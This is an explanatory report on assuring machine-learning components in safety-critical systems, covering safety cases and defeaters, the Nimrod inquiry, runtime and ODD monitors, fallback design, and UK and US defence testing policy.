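
### The same detector with real pictures

One of the York researchers also applied ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, to the traffic-sign detector. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, describes a data set of about 52,000 images from German roads with 43 classes of sign, although the car is meant for the UK. It lists each data requirement next to what the team found, so readers can check one against the other.

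The team removed signs that Britain doesn't use and established that the German camera was comparable to the car's own. A reviewer could then ask whether it matters that German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. The team also merged some wildlife warnings into a single class because they were too rare, which is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

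Completeness was harder to achieve. The six listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but the average class has only about 1,200 images, so the data could not have included every combination for every sign, even before the team set aside a fifth of the images for testing. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which are fewer, but there were still too few images with heavy rain. The team filled gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

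The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. This result is useful, but it is not enough to support a claim about driving in fog. That would require establishing how thick a real fog 0.5 represents and, because Hawkins takes a competent human driver as the standard, how well such drivers spot signs in it. The example goes through the process once, whereas a real project would repeat it several times.

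### Adelard's templates and recorded doubts

Adelard wrote its templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with two uses in mind: an autonomous vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Both would have at most passive defences, such as armour. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. The overall argument is that the requirements capture safe behaviour, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. Each requirement should trace back to a stated need, which in defence often comes from a "concept of use", a document related to the ConOps.

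Bloomfield and colleagues left two significant subjects for later: how people and the machine work together, and how to assure the software and hardware that run the model. The first is a serious omission for anyone whose case depends on an alert operator. They also say that a template should support the user's own thinking. A team that only fills in the names reduces the argument to a checklist.

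To discourage this, they built in defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For the stop-sign detector, it could be a set of pictures taken in ordinary British fog on which the score drops to 0.8. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support for the claim is inadequate, whether or not the claim is true.

The published stop-sign example contains a good candidate for the undercutting kind. The argument must establish that a detector that meets the 0.90 target will also place signs within 1.2 metres. In both versions, the plan is to show that any box overlap poor enough to fail the target also breaks the distance limit. But the argument needs the converse, that a detector that breaks the limit will fail the target. Otherwise, a detector could score 0.92 and still put some signs two metres out of place.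 This error doesn't mean that the detector misplaces signs, and the team could find out by measuring the distances directly. But a reader can find this sort of error only when the reasoning is written down.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby introduced an approach of the same name, in which defeaters are central. They ask authors to search actively for defeaters, and even to write a counter-case for the opposite conclusion, because people who have spent months defending a claim tend to notice what supports it. The finished case records the defeaters and the answers to them. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer deductive steps, in which the broader claim must be true if the narrower ones are. An author who can't make a step deductive has probably left something out, like the low chlorine dose at the water works.

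Reviewers have to judge how much confidence remains once the defeaters have been answered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express this confidence. Adelard calls the calculation of confidence a research topic and expects that reviewers will often just judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. Two competent reviewers may well disagree. A doubt that nobody thinks of also goes unrecorded, and critics find the same weakness in a written ODD. Adelard held two workshops in 2020 with defence officials and outside experts to widen the search for doubts.

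### Nimrod and the charge of paperwork

Critics say that an assurance case easily becomes paperwork to support a decision already made. Their best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft on 2 September 2006. After refuelling in the air, it caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

The Nimrod had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the case had taken nearly four years to produce and had cost more than £400,000 (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

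In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled how this had happened. The original manufacturers wrote the case without involving any operators or engineers at the Nimrods' home base, very few of whom knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, while 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated. The risk that proved fatal was among them, as the case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

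He thinks that the format encourages such failures because people using it set out to show that the equipment is safe when they should be asking why it might not be. He has also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warns that complexity gives people false comfort. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard a similar complaint, that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. Machine learning probably makes the danger worse, because a neural network is harder to inspect than the Nimrod's pipe, which an engineer with doubts could have gone and looked at.

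Defenders of safety cases usually cite Haddon-Cave himself, who calls them invaluable when people use them properly. His review, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house, and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. In December 2009, Haddon-Cave noted in *Nimrod Review* that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

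This defence of the method is only partly convincing. Almost any method would have worked if skilled people had applied it with care, so the Nimrod example is weak evidence on whether assurance cases fail more often than the alternatives. The stronger part of the reply is that the causes were specific and have specific remedies. A case written with the pilots or the shift operators is less likely to miss what they see every day, and a team that must record its doubts can't so easily treat the answer as settled. The team could still avoid real scrutiny by listing twenty easy defeaters and answering them all. Much depends on a capable critic who did not write the case, but the safety researcher Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, found that people too often lacked the skills to challenge a case.

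### What reviews have found

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) support safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they describe the evidence for the method's value as poor. The three, two of whom also helped to write AMLAS, found literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects, but very little systematic testing. They add, reasonably, that most other safety activities have the same problem, since accidents have many causes and no company will pay to develop a system twice for comparison. But writing a safety case costs money that might otherwise fund other safety work, so a useless one would do some harm. They propose comparing safety cases with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

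*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies collected by August 2025. Among the weaknesses it identifies are that authors offer test results as evidence without saying what would make them good enough or tracing them to a claim, and that they argue from comparisons without an explicit threshold. At the water works, "no worse than our operators" would be weak support if nobody had measured how often the operators choose a bad dose, or decided how often is too often. The review covers mainly research papers, a few of them about conventional systems, and its findings may not hold for the confidential cases that manufacturers submit to regulators.

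The defects extend beyond the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which draws on defeaters reported in published cases, describes assurance cases as often incomplete, inconsistent or unsound.

Researchers are also writing patterns for newer kinds of system. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, cover cars that take instructions in ordinary language and must refuse dangerous ones, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian. Their worked case concerns the driving model SimLingo. They state in the context attached to the top claim that the model runs in a simulator and that the simulated vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. This is good practice because it shows the reader that a claim about public roads would need a different context and new evidence.

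Better argument patterns will not supply the evidence that an argument needs. Paterson and colleagues say that defining precise safety metrics for a learned component and justifying its data on safety grounds are still open problems. A team that claims a very low failure rate must also show that it has run enough tests to support that figure, however good the rest of its argument is.

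## The case for limiting what the model is trusted to do

A team that cannot show a very low failure rate for its model may still show that the model's failures do no harm. Suppose the water works installs a chlorine pump too small to overdose the supply even at full speed, as long as the flow stays above a stated minimum. No output of the dosing model can then cause an overdose. An engineer can check this from the pump's capacity and the minimum flow, and it remains true even if the developers retrain the model or collected no winter data.

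Controlled development and assurance cases both depend on people anticipating the conditions that matter. A limit placed close to the point of harm depends on this much less. For example, a boiler's relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise. Engineers can also build such limits from conventional parts, which they know how to specify, trace and test. They then have to show only that a small piece of ordinary equipment works, rather than that a neural network is always right.

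Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, distinguishes three claims that a developer could make about a component that will sometimes fail. The developer could claim that the rest of the system can tolerate any output, that other parts of the system, including people, will stop the dangerous outputs, or that the component removes more risk than it adds. Harmless outputs alone don't justify using the model, because a random number generator limited to a safe range would be harmless too. The owners must also show that the model is preferable to a conventional alternative.

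### Advice, overrides, monitors and fallbacks

In the simplest arrangement, the model advises and a person acts, as at the water works. Adelard considers this the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, with people approving all decisions or just the key ones. For more critical uses, the model might act only when someone asks it to do a specified task. A person can also supervise a system that acts on its own, but must notice a problem before they can stop it.

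A conventional safety function can override the model. The controller at the water works blocks any dose above a fixed maximum and does not otherwise evaluate the model's proposal. The limit can also be physical, such as a stop on a valve or a fence around a robot. Such limits work best when the model's output is simple, because every permitted combination of outputs has to be safe. Doses of coagulant and acid that are each within their limits might be harmful together.

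Runtime monitors can check the model's surroundings and inputs, its internal state, or its outputs. In the runway aid, an input monitor might compare the image's brightness with the ODD, and an output monitor might reject a runway that jumps 300 metres sideways between frames. A monitor of the internal state would use the network's estimate of its uncertainty. Adelard warns that such confidence values are at best approximate, and advises against treating them as probabilities or basing reliability calculations on them.

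Detecting a fault helps only if the system has something safe to do next. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an aviation standard, ASTM F3269-21, in which a monitor supervises the complex function and hands control to a simpler recovery function when an output passes a preset threshold. The standard leaves the threshold and the switching rules to the designer.

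Those choices are difficult. In patchy haze the runway guidance could flicker on and off, so the designer might require several seconds of good images before the guidance returns. The warning must also come early enough for the pilot to notice and respond.

Some tasks have no conventional fallback. Adelard observes that if ordinary software could do everything the model does, people would presumably use it, so the fallback will usually be a person. The water works has a better fallback than most because operators can dose from a chart, though perhaps less economically. The runway aid can fall back on the pilot only if the pilot can see the runway, which is one reason to restrict the aid to good weather.

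### Fitting a model into an existing plant

CISA's guidance on operational technology groups uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment into levels. The sensors and valves at Level 0 supply data for training. Local controllers at Level 1 can run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At Level 2, where operators supervise a single process, models look for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers the whole site, and models there predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations, as the dosing model does. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where AI can improve workflows and search plant and office data for threats.

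A model's level affects how much protection lies between its errors and the physical process. A bad recommendation at Level 3 normally has to get past a person and a controller, but a model inside a Level 1 controller may act on a valve directly. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Much of the equipment in older plants lacks standardised data formats, and an AI system may be too slow for a control process, especially if the data have to travel to a cloud service and back. Each connection also adds complexity and a possible route for an attacker. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the model, so that the model has no permanent access to the control network. In such a design, the dosing model cannot return a proposal by the route the data took, so an operator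 has to enter the accepted dose, or the engineers have to build a separate, narrow connection for it.

CISA recommends testing in stages, starting on purpose-built infrastructure, where crude simulations allow quick repetition. More realistic trials then use real hardware outside production before testing moves to the live plant. CISA also advises owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI control, and to extend their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the model's failures, including how to bypass or replace it. These measures are sensible, but the guidance leaves the threshold values to each owner.

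Limiting trust in a model transfers some of the assurance work to the equipment around it. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a runtime monitor that recognises hazardous situations and system faults in an electric aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter. Because the aircraft's safety depends on the monitor, the team had to follow strict aeronautical standards when developing it. They generated the monitor's core from a specification, then added a separate layer that adapts the core to recorded flight logs, test rigs with simulated or real hardware, and test flights. This let them keep up with frequent changes to the aircraft without altering the core.

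### From the water sensor to the chlorine valve

At the waterworks, engineers would have to turn the operating concept into requirements for every connection between the river and the treated water. The figures in this example are invented, but a real specification would need the same kind.

| Connection | Interface | Timing | Alarm and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to model | Each reading carries its unit, its time and a flag for a suspect sensor | No reading may be over 2 minutes old | The model stops proposing doses, and the screen names the missing reading |
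| Model to operator | The screen shows the proposed dose, the current dose and the readings used | A proposal appears every 5 minutes and then expires | If none appears, an alarm sounds and the operator doses from a chart |
| Operator to controller | Only an accepted dose can pass | The controller responds within 10 seconds | The controller refuses doses outside 1 to 3 milligrams per litre and displays the reason |
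| Controller to valve | The controller sends a position and receives the measured chlorine flow | The controller compares them every second | If they disagree, it shuts the valve, starts a standby line and sounds an alarm |
| Final analyser to safety function | A separate sensor measures chlorine in the treated water | The result lags the dose by 15 minutes | A high or low value sounds an alarm and stops water leaving the works |

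The safety function in the last row protects against too little chlorine as well as too much, but its analyser has a 15-minute delay. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, 250 cubic metres pass in that time, so the works needs a tank that can hold at least that much water. Without the tank, the water would leave the works before the safety function detected the error.

The fallback also has to suit the conditions in which the model is likely to fail. Keeping the last accepted dose is reasonable in a dry week but not in a storm, when a sensor may foul and the model may stop. The chart therefore has to cover muddy water, and one person on a night shift must be able to use it. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, including alternative sensors and their own senses. This would also give them practice working without the AI.

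Even with all the alarms in the table, fixed limits can permit a dose that is too low. For example, 1.2 milligrams per litre is within the permitted range but could be too low for a muddy river. The engineers could raise the minimum to suit the worst water, but that would waste chlorine for most of the year. They could instead make the minimum depend on cloudiness, but the safety function would then rely on another sensor and on knowledge of the process. Adelard describes this trade-off in general terms, saying that tighter limits make a system easier to monitor but remove some of the reason for using AI.

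### Military aviation, nuclear sites and a technical report

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, has adopted much of this approach. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and work within a defined ODD. Designers can make the learned part less critical by adding safety monitors, developed with traditional techniques, to bound the behaviour of the whole system. Systems that adapt during use would be a significant challenge to certify if they had a safety function. On uncrewed aircraft outside the full certification scheme, such adaptive systems might need manual overrides, "kill" switches or restrictions on the operation.

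The Military Aviation Authority says it cannot yet prescribe a solution to the problems of requirements and verification without architectural protection, but it does not accept such protection as a replacement for the other approaches. It refers applicants to EASA's guidance and to AMLAS, and says that testing cannot cover all foreseeable conditions or replace proper development. Applicants also have to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable where AI replaces software or a human decision.

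Nuclear regulation in Britain mostly sets goals rather than prescribing designs. Operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and any justification for using AI must show that they have done so. According to Adelard, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published its strategic approach to AI in April 2024 and, that September, a joint paper with its Canadian and US counterparts on what developers should consider. An earlier Adelard study, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), found that the regulator's safety principles were strong but that the guidance on applying them would need interpretation for machine learning.

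In its 2026 report, Adelard doubts that developers can be as confident in an AI component as in conventional equipment. It expects them to argue mainly from the application's hazards, the controls on those hazards and the benefits of using AI. It suggests that owners might begin with systems that have no safety role. Both reports advise the regulator and do not state its policy.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report of 2024 on AI and functional safety, offers a way to describe how far a design has limited its trust. It sorts applications by how they use AI:

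- At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system in operation. A1 allows it to make decisions automatically, and A2, which includes diagnostics, does not.
- At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop such a system, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At level D, the designers have separated the AI well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

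The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are sufficient for Class II only when combined with other known methods. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for Class III.

The dosing model would probably be at level C, since frequent bad proposals would make the plant rely on the cap more often. If the owners replaced the cap with a neural network, that network would be at A1 and would need much stronger evidence. The classification helps people agree on a model's role, but a design reaches level D only if somebody proves the separation.

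ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that would turn its guidance into requirements. Adelard's March 2026 overview of current standards lists TR 5469 but not TS 22440.

### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

The best in-flight measurements of a monitor come from another team at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Torens and colleagues studied an air taxi that has to check its landing pad for people. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield at Cochstedt and used a neural network to look for mannequins in the camera image. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. On six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one of these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

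The team recorded 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins it found.

| Images counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

This is good evidence that a few simple measurements can separate conditions in which the network works well from those in which it does not. The monitor took altitude, speed and angle from other sensors, so it did not depend on the camera. But the figures are better because images were left out, not because the network improved. The gap would have been smaller with fewer flights outside the ODD.

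The network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and an ODD monitor gives no warning of those misses. Limits on the output would not help either, because "nobody on the pad" is a normal output. A landing system could compare many frames, but the network may miss a person in deep shadow in every frame.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. They compared four properties of the images: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of visible edges. The first three hardly changed. The edge measure separated the images completely, at no more than 0.01 for the blurred ones and at least 0.1 for the rest. A monitor without the edge measure might well have missed the blur, so detecting it depended on somebody choosing the right property.

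Torens and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the tests. The monitor did not have independent hardware, which certification might require, and its output was not connected to the autopilot. The tests therefore covered detection but not whether an air taxi would break off its landing in time.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The DLR team's checks include an ODD monitor, which compares the conditions with a written specification, and out-of-distribution detection, which compares the input with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor of the model's own behaviour and connects all three in series for a runway detector.

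Their ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach. The next monitor measures the same four image properties as the DLR team's and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. After the network runs, the last monitor compares the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections in training.

Each monitor covers a weakness of the one before it. The ODD monitor cannot detect fog or a dirty lens, because neither changes the aircraft's position, but either may change the image properties. The model can also give a wrong answer on an image that looks ordinary, and only the last monitor might catch that error.

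The training data may also not match the written ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway data set, about 64%, lay within the permitted approach. They removed the other images before training. If they had kept them, an input from outside the ODD could still have resembled the training data.

A monitor can be evaluated by its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Suppose the network is wrong on 40 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 30 of these along with 96 that the network got right. The safety gain is the 30 rejected errors, the residual hazard is the 10 errors that remain, and the availability cost is the 96 good images lost. A supplier who reported only that the monitor "catches 75% of errors" would omit how often the guidance disappears, which is what the pilot notices most.

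*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of detection methods and criticises researchers who equate a detector's accuracy with safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in a case that leads to a serious accident. Models also sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs correctly, and rejecting those inputs reduces availability for no benefit.

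Detection is hardest when the unfamiliar input resembles familiar ones, as a taxiway resembles a runway in texture and shape. One method in the review identified such near cases more than 90% of the time on image benchmarks, but it was given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a designer may not know. In a comparison of several other methods, none was best on every data set and model. Hodge and colleagues add that little work has verified these detectors in safety-critical uses, and that fields other than image analysis lack standard benchmarks.

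Adelard firmly concludes that developers should not rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors, and should instead make the model more robust and work out in the hazard analysis what such an error could do. This is consistent with the DLR results, because altitude and speed are easy to measure and compare with a limit. Adelard's doubts apply mainly to monitors that have to interpret an image or another complex input.

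### Shared blind spots, false alarms and over-reliance

The very low failure rates calculated for layered protection depend on the layers failing independently. If one in 1,000 of a model's proposals is harmful and an independent guard misses one in 1,000 of those, harm gets through once in a million proposals. But if a tenth of the harmful proposals have a cause that also defeats the guard, harm gets through about once in 10,000 proposals, a hundred times as often, even though neither part has become less reliable by itself.

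A model and its monitor can share several causes of failure. If the dosing model and its monitor both read the same fouled cloudiness sensor, both will respond to muddy water as if it were clear, and an intruder who altered that reading could defeat both. A monitor that learns what is normal from the model's training data can inherit the gaps in those data, and one that reads the network's internal values depends on the network itself. Separate sensors and conventional logic reduce the problem, so the case for limiting trust is much stronger when the monitor is a chlorine analyser with a fixed threshold than when it is another neural network.

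Checks also raise false alarms, and these add up. If each of four independent image checks rejected 1% of good images, together they would reject nearly 4%. At the water works, the model makes a proposal every five minutes, or about 2,000 a week. If one in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, the operators get about 20 false alarms a week and at most two real ones. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the rate of real problems. It also warns that alarm errors can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators who have investigated 20 false alarms may check the next alarm less carefully.

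Loosening the monitor reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. The owners can use a strict monitor when the fallback is safe and causes little disruption, but an aborted landing or a plant shutdown may carry risks of its own, so in those cases they cannot treat every rejection as harmless.

The human barrier is the hardest to assess, because a wrong dose looks like any other number. An operator who has accepted good doses for six months has little reason to question a dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre, especially when checking it could take ten minutes and approving it takes one click.

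CISA cites no study of how common such over-reliance is, so a safety argument that depends on the operator rejecting bad proposals needs its own figure for how often operators reject them. The owners could get one by running a trial with the valve disconnected, including some deliberately wrong doses, and counting how many each shift accepts.

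## The case for testing the whole system in realistic operations

A trial like that at the water works would measure the model, the screen and the operators together. Nobody could predict the result from the model's test score alone, because the result also depends on how the screen shows a dose, how busy the shift is and how many good proposals the operators have just accepted. Many people in defence apply the same reasoning to everything they buy. They trust a system once its ordinary users have made it work on the real equipment against people trying to defeat it.

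A hypothetical example is a device that warns an army convoy about small drones. A camera and a microphone on the lead vehicle feed a model, which sounds an alert, and the vehicle's commander decides whether to halt, scatter or switch on a jammer. The ConOps describes day and night driving by a three-person crew, in convoys that fly their own drones. The model detects 95% of the drones in a set of stored recordings.

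In a week-long exercise, the convoy's own drones might set off the alert every few minutes, until the commander turns down the volume. Engine noise might drown out the microphone at normal convoy speed. The jammer might cut the link between the camera and the computer. By the third day, the soldiers playing the enemy might have noticed that the device is slow to detect drones just above the treetops and started flying all their drones there. The device would be close to useless, even though the 95% figure would still be correct for the recordings.

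Engineers could have foreseen some of these problems by putting engine noise in the ODD, or by recording a doubt about false alarms in the assurance case. The best argument for field trials is that they can also expose problems nobody foresaw. Limiting trust in the model also helps less here than at the water works, because the damage comes from the drone the device missed rather than from the device itself.

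The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations, and recommends revising the measures as development proceeds. It doesn't say how large any gap might be, so each programme has to find that out for itself.

### Verification and validation

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, defines verification as demonstrating that a system meets its requirements and validation as demonstrating that it meets its users' needs.

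Suppose the army specified that the convoy device must detect drones at 500 metres and sound the alert within two seconds. Testers fly drones at measured distances, and the device passes. But a drone moving at 15 metres a second covers 500 metres in about 33 seconds, and a trial might show that the crew needs 40 seconds to halt and take cover. The device would meet its specification, but the specified distance would be too short. More verification would not reveal this, because the testers would still be checking the device against the same 500 metres.

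Operational trials mainly validate a system. They are a poor way to verify it, because a week of trials may include only a few dozen encounters with drones, and if the system misses one at dusk, in drizzle, with the engine running, the miss has several possible causes. Defence testers therefore run simpler tests first.

### From stored recordings to an exercise

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
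|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Recorded inputs | Error rates in the recorded conditions, and differences between versions | The effects of the vehicle, the crew and the enemy |
| Simulation | The model, and sometimes the crew | Behaviour in rare or dangerous situations, over thousands of repetitions | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | The final computer, with some of the sensors and data links | Delays, lost data, and changes caused by shrinking the model | Weather, terrain and human behaviour |
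| Developmental trial | The complete device, on a range, with engineers present | Faults between components, and performance in controlled conditions | How ordinary crews treat it under stress |
| Operational test | Ordinary crews, a whole mission and an opposing team | Whether the crews achieve their task, and how they and the enemy adapt | Rare failures, and conditions absent from the exercise |

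The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how US forces should operationally test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its wording puts more weight on testing the whole system, listing what tests of the model by itself "may" include but what tests of the model within the complete system "must" include. The required elements include the model's interaction with its users and the consequences of its errors.

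Besides the usual training, validation and test sets, the department requires an independent test set. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both measure the model the same way, but the independent set is hidden from developers. It has to be representative of operations and include examples unlike the training data, and testers may add spurious or erroneous inputs. For the convoy device, it could include recordings of a flock of starlings and recordings from a microphone clogged with mud. The British Ministry of Defence calls the independent set "verification data" and uses "test data" for what developers consult to decide when training is finished, so a supplier that works for both countries should ask which definition applies in a contract.

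Simulation allows many more repetitions than live testing on a range. The Pentagon combines live equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, so a real vehicle on a range could receive the sensor signals of forty simulated drones. The department wants this approach especially for rare and dangerous conditions. The simulated drones need to behave realistically, because if they all fly in a straight line, even ten thousand simulated attacks will show only how well the device detects drones that fly straight. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, insists that teams couple digital models with live data to update the models and keep them realistic.

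Running the model on its final computer tests whether compression has changed its answers, which aviation engineers also check. The operational test also measures the people using the system. The Department of Defense wants testers to find out how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time. It also wants testers to assess the operators' mental and physical state quantitatively. These measurements would capture a commander who turns down the alert, which the model's error rate would miss.

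### What British policy requires

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate an AI system across its ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the ODD. If the convoy device's ODD extends to 60 kilometres an hour, the team would test it at 59 and 61 as well as at 30. It would also test a speed at which the microphone is useless. The device should then report that its microphone is unusable, because silence would suggest to the crew that the sky is clear.

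When a team demonstrates performance anywhere other than in the final operational system, such as in a simulator or on a different vehicle, it must analyse and mitigate the differences. The ministry also recommends, but does not require, evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the ODD it covered.

These duties continue once the system is in service. Somebody must monitor the operating environment and the system's performance to check that the system is still within its ODD and still performs acceptably. The ministry lets each team decide how often to do this. After an update, the team must test the old behaviours as well as the new ones, because further training can make a model lose abilities. For example, a convoy device retrained to detect a new type of drone may have become worse at detecting the old ones.

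Besides trials, JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the AI's particular safety and security risks and include them in the wider safety case. The ministry wants this analysis to consider hostile as well as benign surroundings. The Military Aviation Authority likewise does not accept testing as a replacement for proper development. Where AI replaces a person or older equipment, a team may argue that the risk is no greater than before, and field trials are well suited to supporting that argument. For example, the army could send half the convoys out without the device, count how many drones their crews spot unaided, and compare the result with that of the convoys carrying it.

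The ministry requires the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. Suppliers must demonstrate their competence, and those who build on third-party software or data must explain convincingly why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must be recorded. The ministry also advises its contract teams to consider access to data and algorithms throughout the system's life, because without it the ministry would struggle to retest or retrain the model once the supplier was no longer involved.

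Many of these obligations are less strict in practice than as written. The ministry, in its cover note of November 2024, calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which Whittaker summarises for suppliers in *AI and Defence*. The handbook provides templates for model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and for system cards, which do the same for the complete system and its surroundings. It presents assurance as a repeated cycle and recommends that business, technical and user groups all take part. Whittaker concludes that suppliers will need evidence about the whole system as well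 as performance figures for the model. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when he wrote.

### American policy and its revision

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as the general policy it implements, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). As issued, the manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until the procedures for testing them mature. For the earlier stages, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025).

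Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023, most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the system must be tested again to confirm that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features.

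Whether a system needs this testing depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) describes continuing disagreement over the definition in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend it to the whole "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it. Testers would then have to examine the network that connects sensors, software and weapons, which is much harder to assemble on a range than one drone.

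On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the current public version. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop standard methods of testing AI for national security, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no testing protocols specific to AI. The manual supplies some for supervised models, so generative AI is the largest gap for the new methods to fill.

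Meanwhile, the office responsible for the manual has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. The army, navy and air force still run the trials through their own test agencies, but the order left fewer people outside the services who can tell them that a test plan is inadequate. DOT&E has to approve any departure from the manual for programmes on its oversight list.

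### Fighters flown by software

The most prominent military trials of machine learning involve combat aircraft, and they began in simulation. In August 2020, in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors. Heron trained the program with reinforcement learning, one of the techniques that the Pentagon's manual excludes.

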